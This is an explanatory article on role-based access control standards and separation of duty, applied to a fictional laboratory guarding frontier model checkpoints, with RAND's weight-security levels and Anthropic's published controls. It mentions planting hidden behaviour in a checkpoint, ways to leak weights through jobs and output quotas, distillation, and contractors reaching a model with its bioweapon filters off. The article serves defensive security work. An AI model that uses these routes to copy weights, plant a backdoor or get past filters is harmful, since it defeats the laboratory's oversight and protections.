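# Role-Based Access Control and Separation of Duty for Teams That Handle Frontier Model Checkpoints

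## Where role-based access control came from and what the standard contains

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a method for deciding who may do what in a computer system. An administrator gives permissions to job roles, such as payroll clerk or evaluation engineer, rather than directly to people, and then gives each person the roles that fit their work. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted a formal version of the method, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved as ANSI INCITS 359 in 2004. The early papers took many of their examples from banks and hospitals. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the largest AI models, must also decide who may do what with the files that hold a trained model.

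### What a laboratory has to protect

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them over weeks or months until the network's output is useful. The training software saves the weights to disk at intervals, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. If the hardware fails, training can resume from the last checkpoint and loses only a few hours of work. Researchers also use old checkpoints to see when a skill appeared or to start a new variant. The model that customers use is normally a late checkpoint plus some further training.

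The obvious danger is that someone copies a checkpoint. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without the laboratory's filters and monitoring, and can train it further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The laboratory cannot get the copy back. A less obvious danger is that someone alters a checkpoint. A person who can overwrite the file can ruin months of computation, or can train a hidden behaviour into the model and leave the altered version where the release team expects the original. The laboratory cannot lock the files away, because much of its staff needs them every day.

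### Access lists, least privilege and separation of duty

One of the oldest tools for controlling access to files is the access control list, which records which users may read, write or delete a given file. Lists work well for a few files and a few people. But if a hypothetical team of eight researchers all need to read fifty checkpoints, the lists need 8 × 50 = 400 entries, and when one researcher leaves, an administrator has to find and delete fifty of them. With a role, the administrator assigns the eight people and fifty permissions to it, which takes 58 entries, and deletes only one when a researcher leaves. *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, NIST's project page, argues for roles mainly because maintaining lists user by user is costly and prone to error.

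In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the standard answer to how much access a person should have, which neither lists nor roles determine. In a tutorial on protecting information in computers, they wrote that every user and program should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This principle of least privilege limits the damage from mistakes as well as theft. For example, a researcher who can only read a checkpoint cannot delete it by accident.

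Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended locks that need two keys, which two different people can hold. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, and so does the military "two-man rule", under which no single officer can launch a nuclear weapon. For the same reason, bookkeepers had long kept the person who approves a payment separate from the person who makes it. David Clark and David Wilson brought this bookkeeping practice into computer security in 1987. They argued that military security was mostly about keeping secrets, whereas businesses cared more about keeping records correct. To keep records correct, a business divides a task such as a purchase among several people, so one person orders the goods, another records their arrival, and a third authorises the payment.

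This division is called separation of duty. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) describes its purpose as ensuring that fraud and major errors require deliberate collusion, which organisations make less likely by giving the parts of a task to people with different skills or divergent interests. For a checkpoint, one person would ask to copy the file out of the secure cluster and a different person would approve the request. A thief with one stolen password could not then copy the file out, but two dishonest employees working together still could.

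### From the 1992 paper to the 2004 standard

*RBAC Standard Rationale* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu, 2007) notes that some banking systems already used roles in the 1970s without calling them that. The formal model came later. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) responded to the US Defense Department's 1983 security criteria, which specified two kinds of access control. Under mandatory control, the system compares a document's secrecy label with the reader's clearance. Under discretionary control, a user who has access to a file may pass that access on to others. Most people thought discretionary control was right for business and civilian government.

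Ferraiolo and Kuhn, both at NIST, thought this was a mistake because in most organisations the organisation, rather than its employees, owns the information they work with. It grants access according to function, so a doctor may prescribe a drug but may not hand the power to prescribe to a nurse. Much the same argument applies to a laboratory, where a researcher who has trained a checkpoint does not own it and should not be able to share it with a colleague at their own discretion.

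Ferraiolo and Kuhn's model had three basic rules. A user must have an active role to do anything beyond logging in, the user must be authorised for that role, and the role must allow the action. Their paper also covered roles built out of other roles and two kinds of separation of duty. In the static kind, nobody who can initiate payments can ever authorise them. Ferraiolo and Kuhn considered that too rigid for many businesses, since the control could cost more than the losses it prevented, so they also described a dynamic kind, in which one person may do both jobs but may not authorise a payment they initiated. The later standard used "dynamic" more narrowly, for a limit on which roles a person may have active at the same time.

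Vendors and researchers took up the idea quickly but in incompatible ways. In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) complained that there was little agreement on what RBAC meant, and proposed four models, now generally known as RBAC96, as a common basis for comparison. RBAC0, the base model, consists of users, roles, permissions and sessions. A session is a period of use in which a person activates some of their roles. RBAC1 adds hierarchies to RBAC0, so that one role can inherit the permissions of another. RBAC2 adds constraints to RBAC0 instead, such as a rule that two roles are mutually exclusive. RBAC3 combines RBAC1 and RBAC2.

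The 1996 article also explained how a role differs from an operating system's user groups. A group is normally just a set of people, while a role ties a set of people to a set of permissions. In Unix it is easy to list a group's members, but finding out what the group can do generally means searching the whole file system. With a role, it should be about equally easy to list the members and the permissions. This difference matters to a laboratory that wants to know what its evaluation team can open.

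NIST's first attempt at a standard followed in July 2000, at a workshop in Berlin. *The NIST Model for Role-Based Access Control* (Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2000) arranged RBAC into four cumulative levels, each adding one requirement. Flat RBAC had the basic users, roles and permissions. Hierarchical RBAC added inheritance between roles, and constrained RBAC added separation of duty. Symmetric RBAC added the ability to look up which permissions belong to which role, as flat RBAC already required for users. The paper also sketched an alternative in which hierarchical RBAC still built on flat RBAC, but the other two features could be added in any order.

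Jaeger and Tidswell replied at the same workshop with the two-page *Rebuttal to the NIST RBAC model proposal* (2000). The 2001 draft credits their comments and a panel discussion in Berlin with helping to shape the next version, but does not link any particular change to them.

That draft no longer had levels. Ferraiolo and colleagues explained that RBAC ranges from very simple to quite elaborate, that no environment needs every feature and that vendors do not build every feature, so any single model would include too much or too little. Ordered levels make this worse, because a product that enforced separation of duty but had no role hierarchy would have ranked at the bottom, next to products with neither. The draft therefore split RBAC into components that a vendor or a buyer can combine, much as the 1996 family of models had already separated hierarchies from constraints. The old top level's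 requirement, that a product can list a role's permissions, became optional because many respected products could not do this and the drafters did not want to exclude them.

NIST's group submitted the draft to INCITS for "fast track" processing on 15 October 2001. Public review ran from 16 November to the end of December, and comments from one of the committee's technical groups led to editorial and some substantive changes. The cover of ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2004) gives 3 February 2004 as the approval date, while NIST dates the adoption to 11 February. INCITS (2004) announced the standard on 2 April, with commercial and homeland security uses in mind.

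### The four components, and what a product must have to conform

The 2004 standard has two main parts. A reference model defines the terms and relations in set notation, and a functional specification lists the operations a system must offer, such as creating a role, assigning a user or checking a request. Both parts are divided into the same four components.

| Component | What it adds | Choices inside it | Necessary to conform? |
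|---|---|---|---|
| Core RBAC | Users, roles, permissions, and sessions in which a person activates some of their roles | Advanced review functions | Yes |
| Hierarchical RBAC | Senior roles that have all the permissions of their junior roles | General (a role may inherit from several others) or limited (a simple tree) | No |
| Static separation of duty (SSD) | A limit on which roles from a given set one person may hold | With or without a hierarchy | No |
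| Dynamic separation of duty (DSD) | A limit on which roles from a given set may be active in one session | None | No |

Under the draft, a product that combines static separation of duty with a role hierarchy must use the version that counts inherited roles. Otherwise, people could get around the limit through a more senior role.

The drafters kept the list short by including a feature only if it was well understood in the research literature and had at least one working implementation. Researchers had already described richer constraints that applied to individual operations and objects as well as roles. The drafters left these out because they knew of no commercial product that had them.

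The conformance clause of the American standard for RBAC requires a system to meet only the core specification. Everything else, including separation of duty, is optional and depends on what the application needs. Suppose a laboratory buys a conforming product without separation of duty and sets up one role that requests the export of a checkpoint and another that approves it. An administrator can assign both roles to the same person. Because the draft requires a core system to let people use several roles at the same time, that person could request and approve an export in one sitting. A purchase contract that asks only for "conformance with INCITS 359" therefore does not guarantee the two-person protection that many readers would expect from the name.

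For access review, the draft requires a core system to be able to list the users of a role and the roles of a user. Listing all the permissions of a role, or everything one person can do to one file, is an optional advanced function. A security team would want these last two lists for a checkpoint, so a buyer who needs them should ask for the functions by name.

A team that buys the right components can still configure them badly. Sandhu and colleagues warned in 1996 that RBAC supports least privilege and separation of duty but cannot enforce them, because a security officer can configure the system to violate both.

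### Revisions and present status

Companies were already adopting RBAC when the standard spread. RTI International, a research institute, estimated in December 2010 that NIST's work on RBAC had saved industry $1.1 billion over several years, and that most users in enterprises of 500 or more people were by then using RBAC. An earlier RTI study, listed in the timeline of NIST's *RBAC Library*, attributed 44 per cent of RBAC's economic impact to the agency's research. NIST describes the $1.1 billion as savings due to its research, though people sometimes quote it as the value of RBAC as a whole, and ANSI's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC), INCITS 359* comes close to doing so. The savings in RTI's analysis came from less employee downtime and cheaper administration, so they are not evidence of how often roles prevent theft.

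An INCITS task group worked on a revision of the standard between 2007 and 2012. At the start of that period, Ninghui Li, Ji-Won Byun and Elisa Bertino published a critique of the standard, and its original proposers replied. The new edition came out on 29 May 2012 and kept the two-part structure.

The standard is still current. ANSI's procedures call for periodic action to reaffirm, revise or withdraw a standard, and the most recent entry in ANSI's online store is INCITS's *Role Based Access Control* (2012) as reaffirmed in 2022, designated INCITS 359-2012 (R2022). The store marks the original 2012 version and the 2017 reaffirmation as historical. NIST has archived its RBAC project and warns that the page may be out of date. Like every American National Standard, the RBAC standard is voluntary, so it binds a laboratory only where a contract or a regulator adopts it.

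Two companion standards fill some of the gaps. One is ANSI's *Requirements for the Implementation and Interoperability of Role Based Access Control* (2011), or INCITS 459, which requires compliant products to have an audit and reporting function. The 2004 standard lacked this requirement, a serious omission for checkpoints because a laboratory that suspects a theft will first want a record of who had access and who used it. INCITS 459 also specifies how two systems can exchange their definitions of roles, users and permissions. It distinguishes business roles, which are jobs such as "research scientist", from IT roles, such as "reader of checkpoints on the training cluster", and covers the IT roles. INCITS reaffirmed the standard in 2026.

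The other companion is ANSI's *Role Based Access Control – Policy-Enhanced* (2012), or INCITS 494. Its scope statement acknowledges two common criticisms of RBAC, that the initial set of roles is hard to design and that roles adapt badly when circumstances change quickly. The standard therefore lets a system consider attributes such as the time of day, and lets rules from outside the RBAC system restrict what a role can do at a given moment. It also extends static constraints beyond pairs and sets of roles to permissions. That could matter for the export example, because a rule that keeps two roles apart does nothing if an administrator gives a single role permission both to request and to approve an export. INCITS reaffirmed the standard in 2022, and the ANSI store lists that version as the most recent, although one commercial catalogue lists the July 2012 printing as inactive.

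## Users, roles, permissions and sessions

Core RBAC, the one component every conforming product must have, uses two lists, one pairing people with roles and the other pairing permissions with roles. Sessions determine which of a person's roles are active at a given moment. The ANSI standard *Information Technology* (2004) defines these parts in set notation, which is easier to follow with a small laboratory as an example.

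### A ten-person laboratory

The laboratory is fictional, and all counts for it are illustrative. It has trained one model and keeps the checkpoint files in one protected store, which counts as a single object. Seven permissions cover the sensitive work, and each belongs to exactly one role.

| Role | Permission | Written as (operation, object) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Query the model | (query, model) | Jun |
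| Trainer | Write weights | (write, weight files) | Ana, Ben |
| Cluster Engineer | Read weight files | (read, weight files) | Eli, Fay |
| Evaluator | Sign the evaluation report | (sign, evaluation report) | Chen, Dara |
| Releaser | Promote to release | (promote, weight files) | Gus |
| Access Administrator | Grant roles | (grant, roles) | Hana |
| Auditor | Read logs | (read, logs) | Ivo |

Querying the model and reading its weight files are different kinds of access. Jun can send the model a question through a server and get an answer. Eli can open the weight files, so he could copy the model and run it elsewhere. Promoting a checkpoint means marking it as the version customers will use.

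Jun leads research but holds only the Researcher role, because core RBAC has no seniority between roles. The division is stricter than a working laboratory would want, since Chen and Dara sign a report on a model they cannot query. An administrator would probably give them the Researcher role as well, which core RBAC allows because one person may hold several roles and several people may hold the same one.

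### The two relations

The model starts from four sets: USERS, ROLES, OPS (operations such as read and write) and OBS (the objects that operations act on). ANSI limits users to human beings for simplicity, although it mentions that the concept could extend to autonomous agents. User assignment is a relation between users and roles:

UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES

USERS × ROLES contains every possible pairing of a person with a role, which makes 10 × 7 = 70 pairs in the laboratory. UA is the subset that the laboratory has chosen, and it has ten pairs, such as (Ana, Trainer). Permission assignment works the same way, with PRMS as the set of permissions:

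PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES

Here PA has seven pairs, such as ((read, weight files), Cluster Engineer). Two functions look up the members and the permissions of a role r:

assigned_users(r) = {u ∈ USERS | (u, r) ∈ UA}

assigned_permissions(r) = {p ∈ PRMS | (p, r) ∈ PA}

assigned_users(r) is the set of users that UA pairs with r. The people who can read the weights are the users assigned to any role that PA pairs with (read, weight files). Only Cluster Engineer has this permission, and assigned_users(Cluster Engineer) = {Eli, Fay}, so two of the ten people can read the weights. Ana and Ben produce the weights but cannot read them.

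The standard's reference model and functional specification define a permission differently. The reference model sets PRMS = 2^(OPS × OBS), which makes a permission any set of operation-object pairs. The laboratory's six operations and five objects give 30 pairs and 2^30 such sets, more than a billion. The commands in the functional specification instead take one operation and one object. Liu and Stoller's rewrite of the specification, *Role-Based Access Control: A Simplified Specification*, treats a permission as a single pair, and the laboratory does the same.

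Core RBAC has no negative permissions. Ferraiolo and colleagues left them out of the 2001 draft, though a vendor may add them. Hana therefore cannot write a rule that lets all Cluster Engineers except Fay read the weights, and has to take the role away from Fay instead.

### From login to refusal

Each session s belongs to one person, session_users(s). Its active roles must come from the roles that person holds, and its permissions are those of all the active roles together:

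session_roles(s) ⊆ {r ∈ ROLES | (session_users(s), r) ∈ UA}

avail_session_perms(s) = ⋃ assigned_permissions(r), for all r ∈ session_roles(s)

Suppose Ana logs in. The standard has no function for checking her password, so other software does that first. The access control system then runs CreateSession with her name, a session identifier and a set of roles to activate, here {Trainer}. It confirms that Ana is a known user and that she holds every role in the set. Her session, s1, now has one permission, (write, weight files).

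When Ana's training job tries to save a checkpoint, the storage system runs CheckAccess(s1, write, weight files), which returns true if at least one role active in s1 has the permission. Trainer is active and has it, so the system saves the file. In the afternoon Ana tries to copy the checkpoint to her workstation, and the system runs CheckAccess(s1, read, weight files). Only the Cluster Engineer role has that permission, and it is not active in s1, so the function returns false and the system refuses the copy.

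If Ana tries to activate the role with AddActiveRole, the function fails because UA does not contain (Ana, Cluster Engineer). She would have to ask Hana for the role. Even after Hana assigned it, Ana could not read until she activated it, because CheckAccess uses the session's active roles and PA, not UA. For the same reason, the system would refuse Eli if he had dropped his role for the day.

### Changing the lists

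Eight administrative commands change the lists. AddUser, DeleteUser, AddRole and DeleteRole add and remove people and roles, and a new role starts with no users and no permissions. AssignUser and DeassignUser change UA, while GrantPermission and RevokePermission change PA. Each command has conditions, none of which depends on who issues it. For instance, AssignUser fails if the person already has the role.

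Suppose Hana removes the Cluster Engineer role from Fay while Fay has a session with that role active. Under the ANSI standard's formal definition, DeassignUser deletes the session, but the accompanying text lets the vendor decide whether to end the session, switch off the role or wait until Fay logs out. The choice hardly matters for most office files, but a two-terabyte checkpoint takes almost four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit link, and a product that waits would let Fay, or a thief with her password, finish the copy. A laboratory should therefore ask its vendor to make role removal take effect immediately, even in active sessions.

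The standard also has no commands for creating or deleting objects, because ANSI assumes that the underlying system has already defined them. Liu and Stoller consider this an omission. The lack of these commands matters more for a training run than for a bank with a stable set of account files, since the run may produce a new checkpoint every few hours. If the laboratory grants access file by file, someone has to run GrantPermission for each one. Granting access to the whole store, as here, gives every new checkpoint the same readers as soon as it appears.

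### Who can read this checkpoint?

The standard has eight review functions for core RBAC, and only two are mandatory.

| Function | Example | Result in the laboratory | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssignedUsers | Cluster Engineer | Eli, Fay | Yes |
| AssignedRoles | Ana | Trainer | Yes |
| RolePermissions | Cluster Engineer | (read, weight files) | No |
| UserPermissions | Ana | (write, weight files) | No |
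| SessionRoles | s1 | Trainer | No |
| SessionPermissions | s1 | (write, weight files) | No |
| RoleOperationsOnObject | Trainer, weight files | write | No |
| UserOperationsOnObject | Eli, weight files | read | No |

A product with only the mandatory functions can list Eli and Fay as Cluster Engineers, but it cannot show that Cluster Engineers can read the weights. Suppose that last year an administrator created a Backup Operator role with the same read permission, gave it to Gus for a storage migration and forgot about it. A security team that checks only the Cluster Engineers finds Eli and Fay but misses Gus, who can also read the weights. Since the laboratory cannot recall a stolen checkpoint, it needs to find the forgotten role before anyone misuses it.

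The optional functions would expose the Backup Operator role only to someone who checked the right role or person, because none of them takes a permission as input. Liu and Stoller proposed adding a function, PermissionRoles, that returns every role with a given permission. Without it, the team has to run RoleOperationsOnObject for each role, or UserOperationsOnObject for each person. That takes ten queries in this laboratory. With 2,000 staff and 300 checkpoints, each a separate object, checking every person would take 600,000. A script can run them, but someone should write it before a leak is suspected.

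Even a complete set of functions can miss someone who can read the weights. ANSI allows GrantPermission to work by editing a file's access control list. If an engineer adds Dara to that list by hand, Dara can read the weights without holding any role that allows it. ANSI describes UserOperationsOnObject as covering permissions a user has directly, but the function's formula counts only those that come through roles, so it would not show Dara's access. The team also needs to compare the functions' results with the access control lists on the storage system.

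### The dispute over sessions

*A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control* (Li, Byun and Bertino, 2007) proposes moving sessions out of core RBAC and making them optional. Li and colleagues had in mind products such as IBM Tivoli and SAM Jupiter, which manage roles centrally for many other systems. Such a product creates accounts and sets group memberships on each target system, and people then work on those systems directly. Because the product never handles sessions, it cannot conform to the standard, although Li and colleagues considered such products one of the most important uses of RBAC.

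In *RBAC Standard Rationale*, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that sessions distinguish RBAC from ordinary user groups. Without sessions, all of a person's roles are active all the time, which can violate least privilege. They also argued that a central product meets the standard in combination with its target systems, and gave NIST's Role Control Center as an example. When a user logs in to a target system, the local session includes the groups that the Role Control Center has assigned, and those groups count as active roles. However, they do not mention any way for the user to choose among the groups. If all the groups are active from login, the combination meets the definition of a session but lacks the least-privilege benefit they claimed for sessions.

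Sessions make almost no difference to the laboratory while each person has one role. They start to matter if Ben covers for Fay during her leave and holds both the Trainer and Cluster Engineer roles. Without sessions, every program Ben runs during Fay's leave, including any malicious code hidden in a software package that his training job uses, can read the weights. Sessions let him train with only Trainer active, so that code cannot copy the weights.

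This protection is limited because AddActiveRole checks only that Ben holds the role and owns the session, and does not require his password again. Someone who has stolen Ben's password can activate Cluster Engineer, and so can malicious code if the product lets programs activate roles on his behalf. A laboratory that relies on sessions to protect its weights should require a fresh login to activate any role that can read them.

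Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu were willing to consider recognising systems without role selection in a later revision if there was enough interest. The scope statement of the revised edition, ANSI's *Information Technology* (2012), still includes creating sessions and activating roles.

### One active role or several

Li and colleagues also wanted the standard to accept products that allow only one active role per session, such as Security-Enhanced Linux. The 2004 standard excludes them. One of their arguments was that if several roles can be active together, each new role a person receives combines with all the roles they already have, unless an administrator adds a constraint. If only one can be active, an administrator who wants to combine permissions has to create a role that contains them, and anyone who reviews the roles can see it.

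They also argued that allowing only one active role at a time makes review easier, since a reviewer can examine each role separately instead of every combination. Seven roles have 127 possible combinations, but a reviewer does not need to check them all. Activating a role only adds permissions, so the most Ben can do in one session is whatever all his roles allow together. One check per person finds that upper limit, so the laboratory needs ten checks. The argument is stronger when constraints forbid some combinations, because the limit is then harder to work out.

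Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that if a session allowed only one active role, administrators would create broad roles that cover whole jobs, or users would have to log in and out repeatedly. If several roles can be active at once, administrators can define narrow roles for single tasks. The reply also warned that people might end up with a separate account for each role, making it harder to hold anyone accountable. But part of the reply addresses systems in which a person can belong to only one role. Li and colleagues proposed limiting only activation, so Ben could hold both of his roles and switch between them.

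The laboratory example supports each side on a different permission. Chen needs to query the model while completing the evaluation report. With one active role, Chen must keep switching, or Hana must add the query permission to Evaluator, which does little harm because querying is among the least dangerous of the seven permissions. Trainers are a harder case. A training job that restarts after a hardware failure has to reload its last checkpoint, so Ana and Ben would occasionally need to read the weights. If Hana added that permission to Trainer, four people could read the weights, and Ana's and Ben's sessions would have that access whenever they were training. With a separate reading role, there would still be four readers, but Ana and Ben could leave that role off until a job needed to restart.

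Whether a session needs several active roles also depends on the size of the laboratory. In the 2001 draft, Ferraiolo and colleagues conceded that the requirement for several active roles seemed appropriate for hundreds or thousands of roles but might not be for tens. The rationale in the 2004 standard omits this concession. With seven roles, one active role per session is a reasonable default, as long as reading the weights stays in a role of its own. But this does not keep two roles completely apart, because the standard lets a person have several sessions. Ben could open one as Trainer and another as Cluster Engineer.

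Muehlbacher and Praher's *DS RBAC* proposes a way to shrink sessions automatically. An administrator sets a timeout, and after a while the session keeps only the smallest roles that cover the permissions the person has recently used. If Eli activated Cluster Engineer in the morning and then spent the day on other work in another role, the system would eventually switch Cluster Engineer off. To pick the smallest roles, the system needs all roles ranked in a single order. The laboratory would have to decide, for example, whether Evaluator is smaller than Releaser, though the two jobs give no basis for ranking them.

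## What research, infrastructure, evaluation and security teams need to do with a checkpoint

Of the ten people in the example laboratory, only Eli and Fay can open the weight files. To do their work, the other eight need the laboratory to give them other ways to use a checkpoint.

### Querying, running a job and opening the files

Besides querying the model or opening its files, a person can run a job, which is a program that loads the weights on their behalf, runs on the cluster and returns a result, such as a test score or a new checkpoint.

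For its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It concluded that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full set of weights. The report describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant for a more capable attacker than the one below. SL3 is the lowest level that aims to stop insiders. At SL3, even authorised users may not read the weights directly and must use an interface that makes copying hard.

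RAND suggested three kinds of interface:

- A certified service offers only functions that the security team has checked. Researchers who adjust a model might get one function that runs the network forwards and returns the final layer's results, and another that sends error signals back through it.
- An output-limited server runs any code its users upload but lets out very little data.
- An isolated network lets engineers do whatever they like with the weights, in a room with no outside connections that nobody may enter or leave with a storage device.

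The restrictions matter because a job can leak the weights even if nobody opens the files. RAND pointed out that an engineer could copy every weight by repeatedly calling a function that returns the weight at a given position. A function that scores the model by any formula the user supplies has the same flaw. The security team therefore has to review the code or limit the output.

RAND's examples of output limits differ widely in how much data they allow out. One caps total output at less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. Another gives each researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. For a one-terabyte model, those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, or 60 per cent of the weights, although this would require 50 dishonest or hacked users. In the example laboratory, Jun, Ana and Ben could take out 36 GB a year between them under the same quota. Their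 two-terabyte model shrinks to 500 GB at four bits per weight, a precision at which RAND noted that models still perform decently, so copying that version would take them almost 14 years.

None of the laboratory's seven permissions covers jobs. Ana's training job runs in her own session, so it cannot reload a checkpoint unless she can read the weights. The laboratory can avoid this with a job service that reads the files under its own account. Before starting a job that produces a checkpoint, the service checks that the person holds (write, weight files). If the job returns only output, it checks for (query, model). Ana and Ben can then restart their runs without being able to read the weights themselves. Because the service is not a person, a review of users and roles may not show that it can read every checkpoint, so the security team has to track its account separately.

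### Research

Much research compares how models behave, which requires querying them, or trains new variants, which requires running jobs. Interpretability research is the hardest case because it examines the weights and activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes an input) to study how the network arrives at its output. RAND warned that popular software for interpretability and debugging gives its users full access to the weights, and so fits none of the three interfaces.

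This is mainly a limitation of the software. The result of an interpretability study is often small, such as a chart or a list of the inputs that trigger a particular pattern. A researcher could compute it on an output-limited server, with full use of the weights, and take away only the result. They could not download the raw activations, the numbers each layer uses to represent each token (a word or part of a word), to study on their own computer. Suppose each layer uses 10,000 numbers of two bytes each per token. One layer's activations for one token would take up 20 KB, and a 1 GB quota would run out after 50,000 tokens. Researchers studying millions of tokens would have to do their analysis on the server.

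Researchers would lose some speed and convenience, and RAND's experts disagreed about how much. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and would hardly hinder legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

### Infrastructure

The infrastructure team runs the clusters and the storage, which brings it closest to the files. When a training run crashes, an engineer may want to attach a debugger, a tool that can read everything in a program's memory, including the weights. Often a job that reports the largest value in each layer or counts invalid numbers can find the fault instead. For the faults that remain, an engineer could work on an isolated network. Such repairs may take longer at higher security levels. At SL5, RAND would leave a critical production fault unsolved for a time rather than connect an outside device to the isolated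 network.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model is cheaper to run. The job must read every weight, but it can do this without showing any of them to a person. In the laboratory, Ana or Ben would start the job because it produces a new checkpoint. The new file is easier to steal because it is smaller. At four bits per weight, the two-terabyte model would take 67 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit link instead of almost four and a half hours. RAND therefore advised laboratories to set output limits as if every weight took four bits.

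Moving a checkpoint to another cluster creates a second full copy. The engineer who starts the transfer doesn't need to open the file, since the storage systems can send it encrypted and keep the key elsewhere. But an engineer who can choose any destination could send the model somewhere it shouldn't go. At SL3, RAND would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy, and would fix the number of copies in advance.

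At SL3, RAND also recommends that at most 100 people be able to run their own code on an output-limited server, at most 50 work with the weights on an isolated network and at most 20 make copies. Some of the experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to roughly the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The laboratory's Cluster Engineer role combines reading and copying, which a larger laboratory would want to separate.

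Anyone who can change the interface's code should also count as a reader, because that person could add a function that exports the weights. RAND treats changes to such code as sensitive and, at SL3, would have at least two people approve them. If Ana helped maintain the job service and could change it alone, she would in effect be a third reader.

### Evaluation and security

Evaluators mostly send many test questions to a model and score the answers, so Chen and Dara need the query permission. They also need to know that the model they tested is the one the laboratory releases. The storage system can give them a checksum, a short number computed from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters it. They can put the checksum in their report without reading the weights.

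Some evaluations require a modified model, for example one trained to stop refusing requests so that evaluators can see what it could do. Modifying the model produces a new checkpoint, and if Chen had write access to the store to save it, Chen could also overwrite the model under evaluation. A Trainer should therefore run the job, or the laboratory should set up a separate store for test variants.

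Outside evaluators can also work through queries. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that it gives third parties access to its most capable models through an API, which lets programs send queries, so that the weights stay under its control.

Query access still needs limits. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in 2026 to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Nobody took any weights. Someone with query access can also train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. rud.is' *Anthropic's August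 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on a security blog, notes that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if roughly 10,000 transcripts clearly improve the other model. A large evaluation could produce that many, so an alarm based on volume alone would go off during Chen's normal work.

The security team needs less access to the model than any other team. Ivo reads the logs, and querying the model or opening its files wouldn't help him much. Security staff do have to test whether someone could steal the weights, and RAND includes attempted thefts in its requirements for SL4. They could run many of these tests on a file of random numbers the same size as the weights.

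### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a developer's controls. It describes the safeguards Anthropic adopted with Claude Opus 4, a model that the company thought might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under two-party control, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also uses role-based access with least privilege, and requires its cloud partners to use role-based access. The report gives the share of employees in security and related roles, 5.2 per cent, but not the number of people who can request the weights.

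In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on the weights, including the second person's approval. Others limit how fast data can leave sensitive systems and reject requests from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials. People with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. At one gigabit per second, a thief with a stolen session would have to log in again four times to copy the laboratory's two-terabyte model, if the system also cuts off transfers in progress when a session expires. The August 2026 report lists the same ten controls, according to rud.is, but the public version withholds caveats on six of them without saying which. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the two-party rule has exceptions.

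The redactions may give less protection against insiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out planned improvements, also leaves out details that could help attackers, but the company shares the full version with all full-time employees.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the governance of a generic frontier laboratory from public material, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found fairly detailed descriptions of access controls and monitoring but nothing that named who writes the access policy, though they stressed that such a person may well exist inside each company. An outsider can therefore learn that a laboratory uses roles, but not who decides what each role may do.

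### Which insiders the protections do not claim to stop

Anthropic says its protections are not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders". It defines the term by access rather than skill, so it covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. In the example laboratory, Eli and Fay would be sophisticated insiders, and so would Ana and Ben if the training cluster counts as such a system, as it presumably does. If every researcher could request temporary access, the whole research team would be insiders whom the protections are not designed to stop.

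Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it activated the protections, to cover sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The earlier version of its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The second approval and the limits on outgoing data still apply to an engineer like Eli, but the company does not claim they would stop him. According to rud.is, Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, although RAND's experts disagreed over its details.

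The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows that a person can take a company's secrets with ordinary job access. US prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a federal jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He wrote software for the graphics chips that run machine-learning work, and according to the indictment, he was authorised to see confidential information about the hardware and software involved. Prosecutors said he pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account.

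The charges against Ding concerned chip and data-centre technology, not model weights. A two-terabyte checkpoint is too large to paste into a notes application, which gives it some protection that documents lack. According to a follow-up RAND report, algorithmic insights, the ideas that improve training, are harder to centralise than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Strict roles for the weight files would not have stopped Ding, because he took material that his job allowed him to read.

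### What the law asks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not limit how many people have access or require any particular control. A developer could probably comply with this provision while acknowledging, as Anthropic does, that some insiders could defeat its protections.

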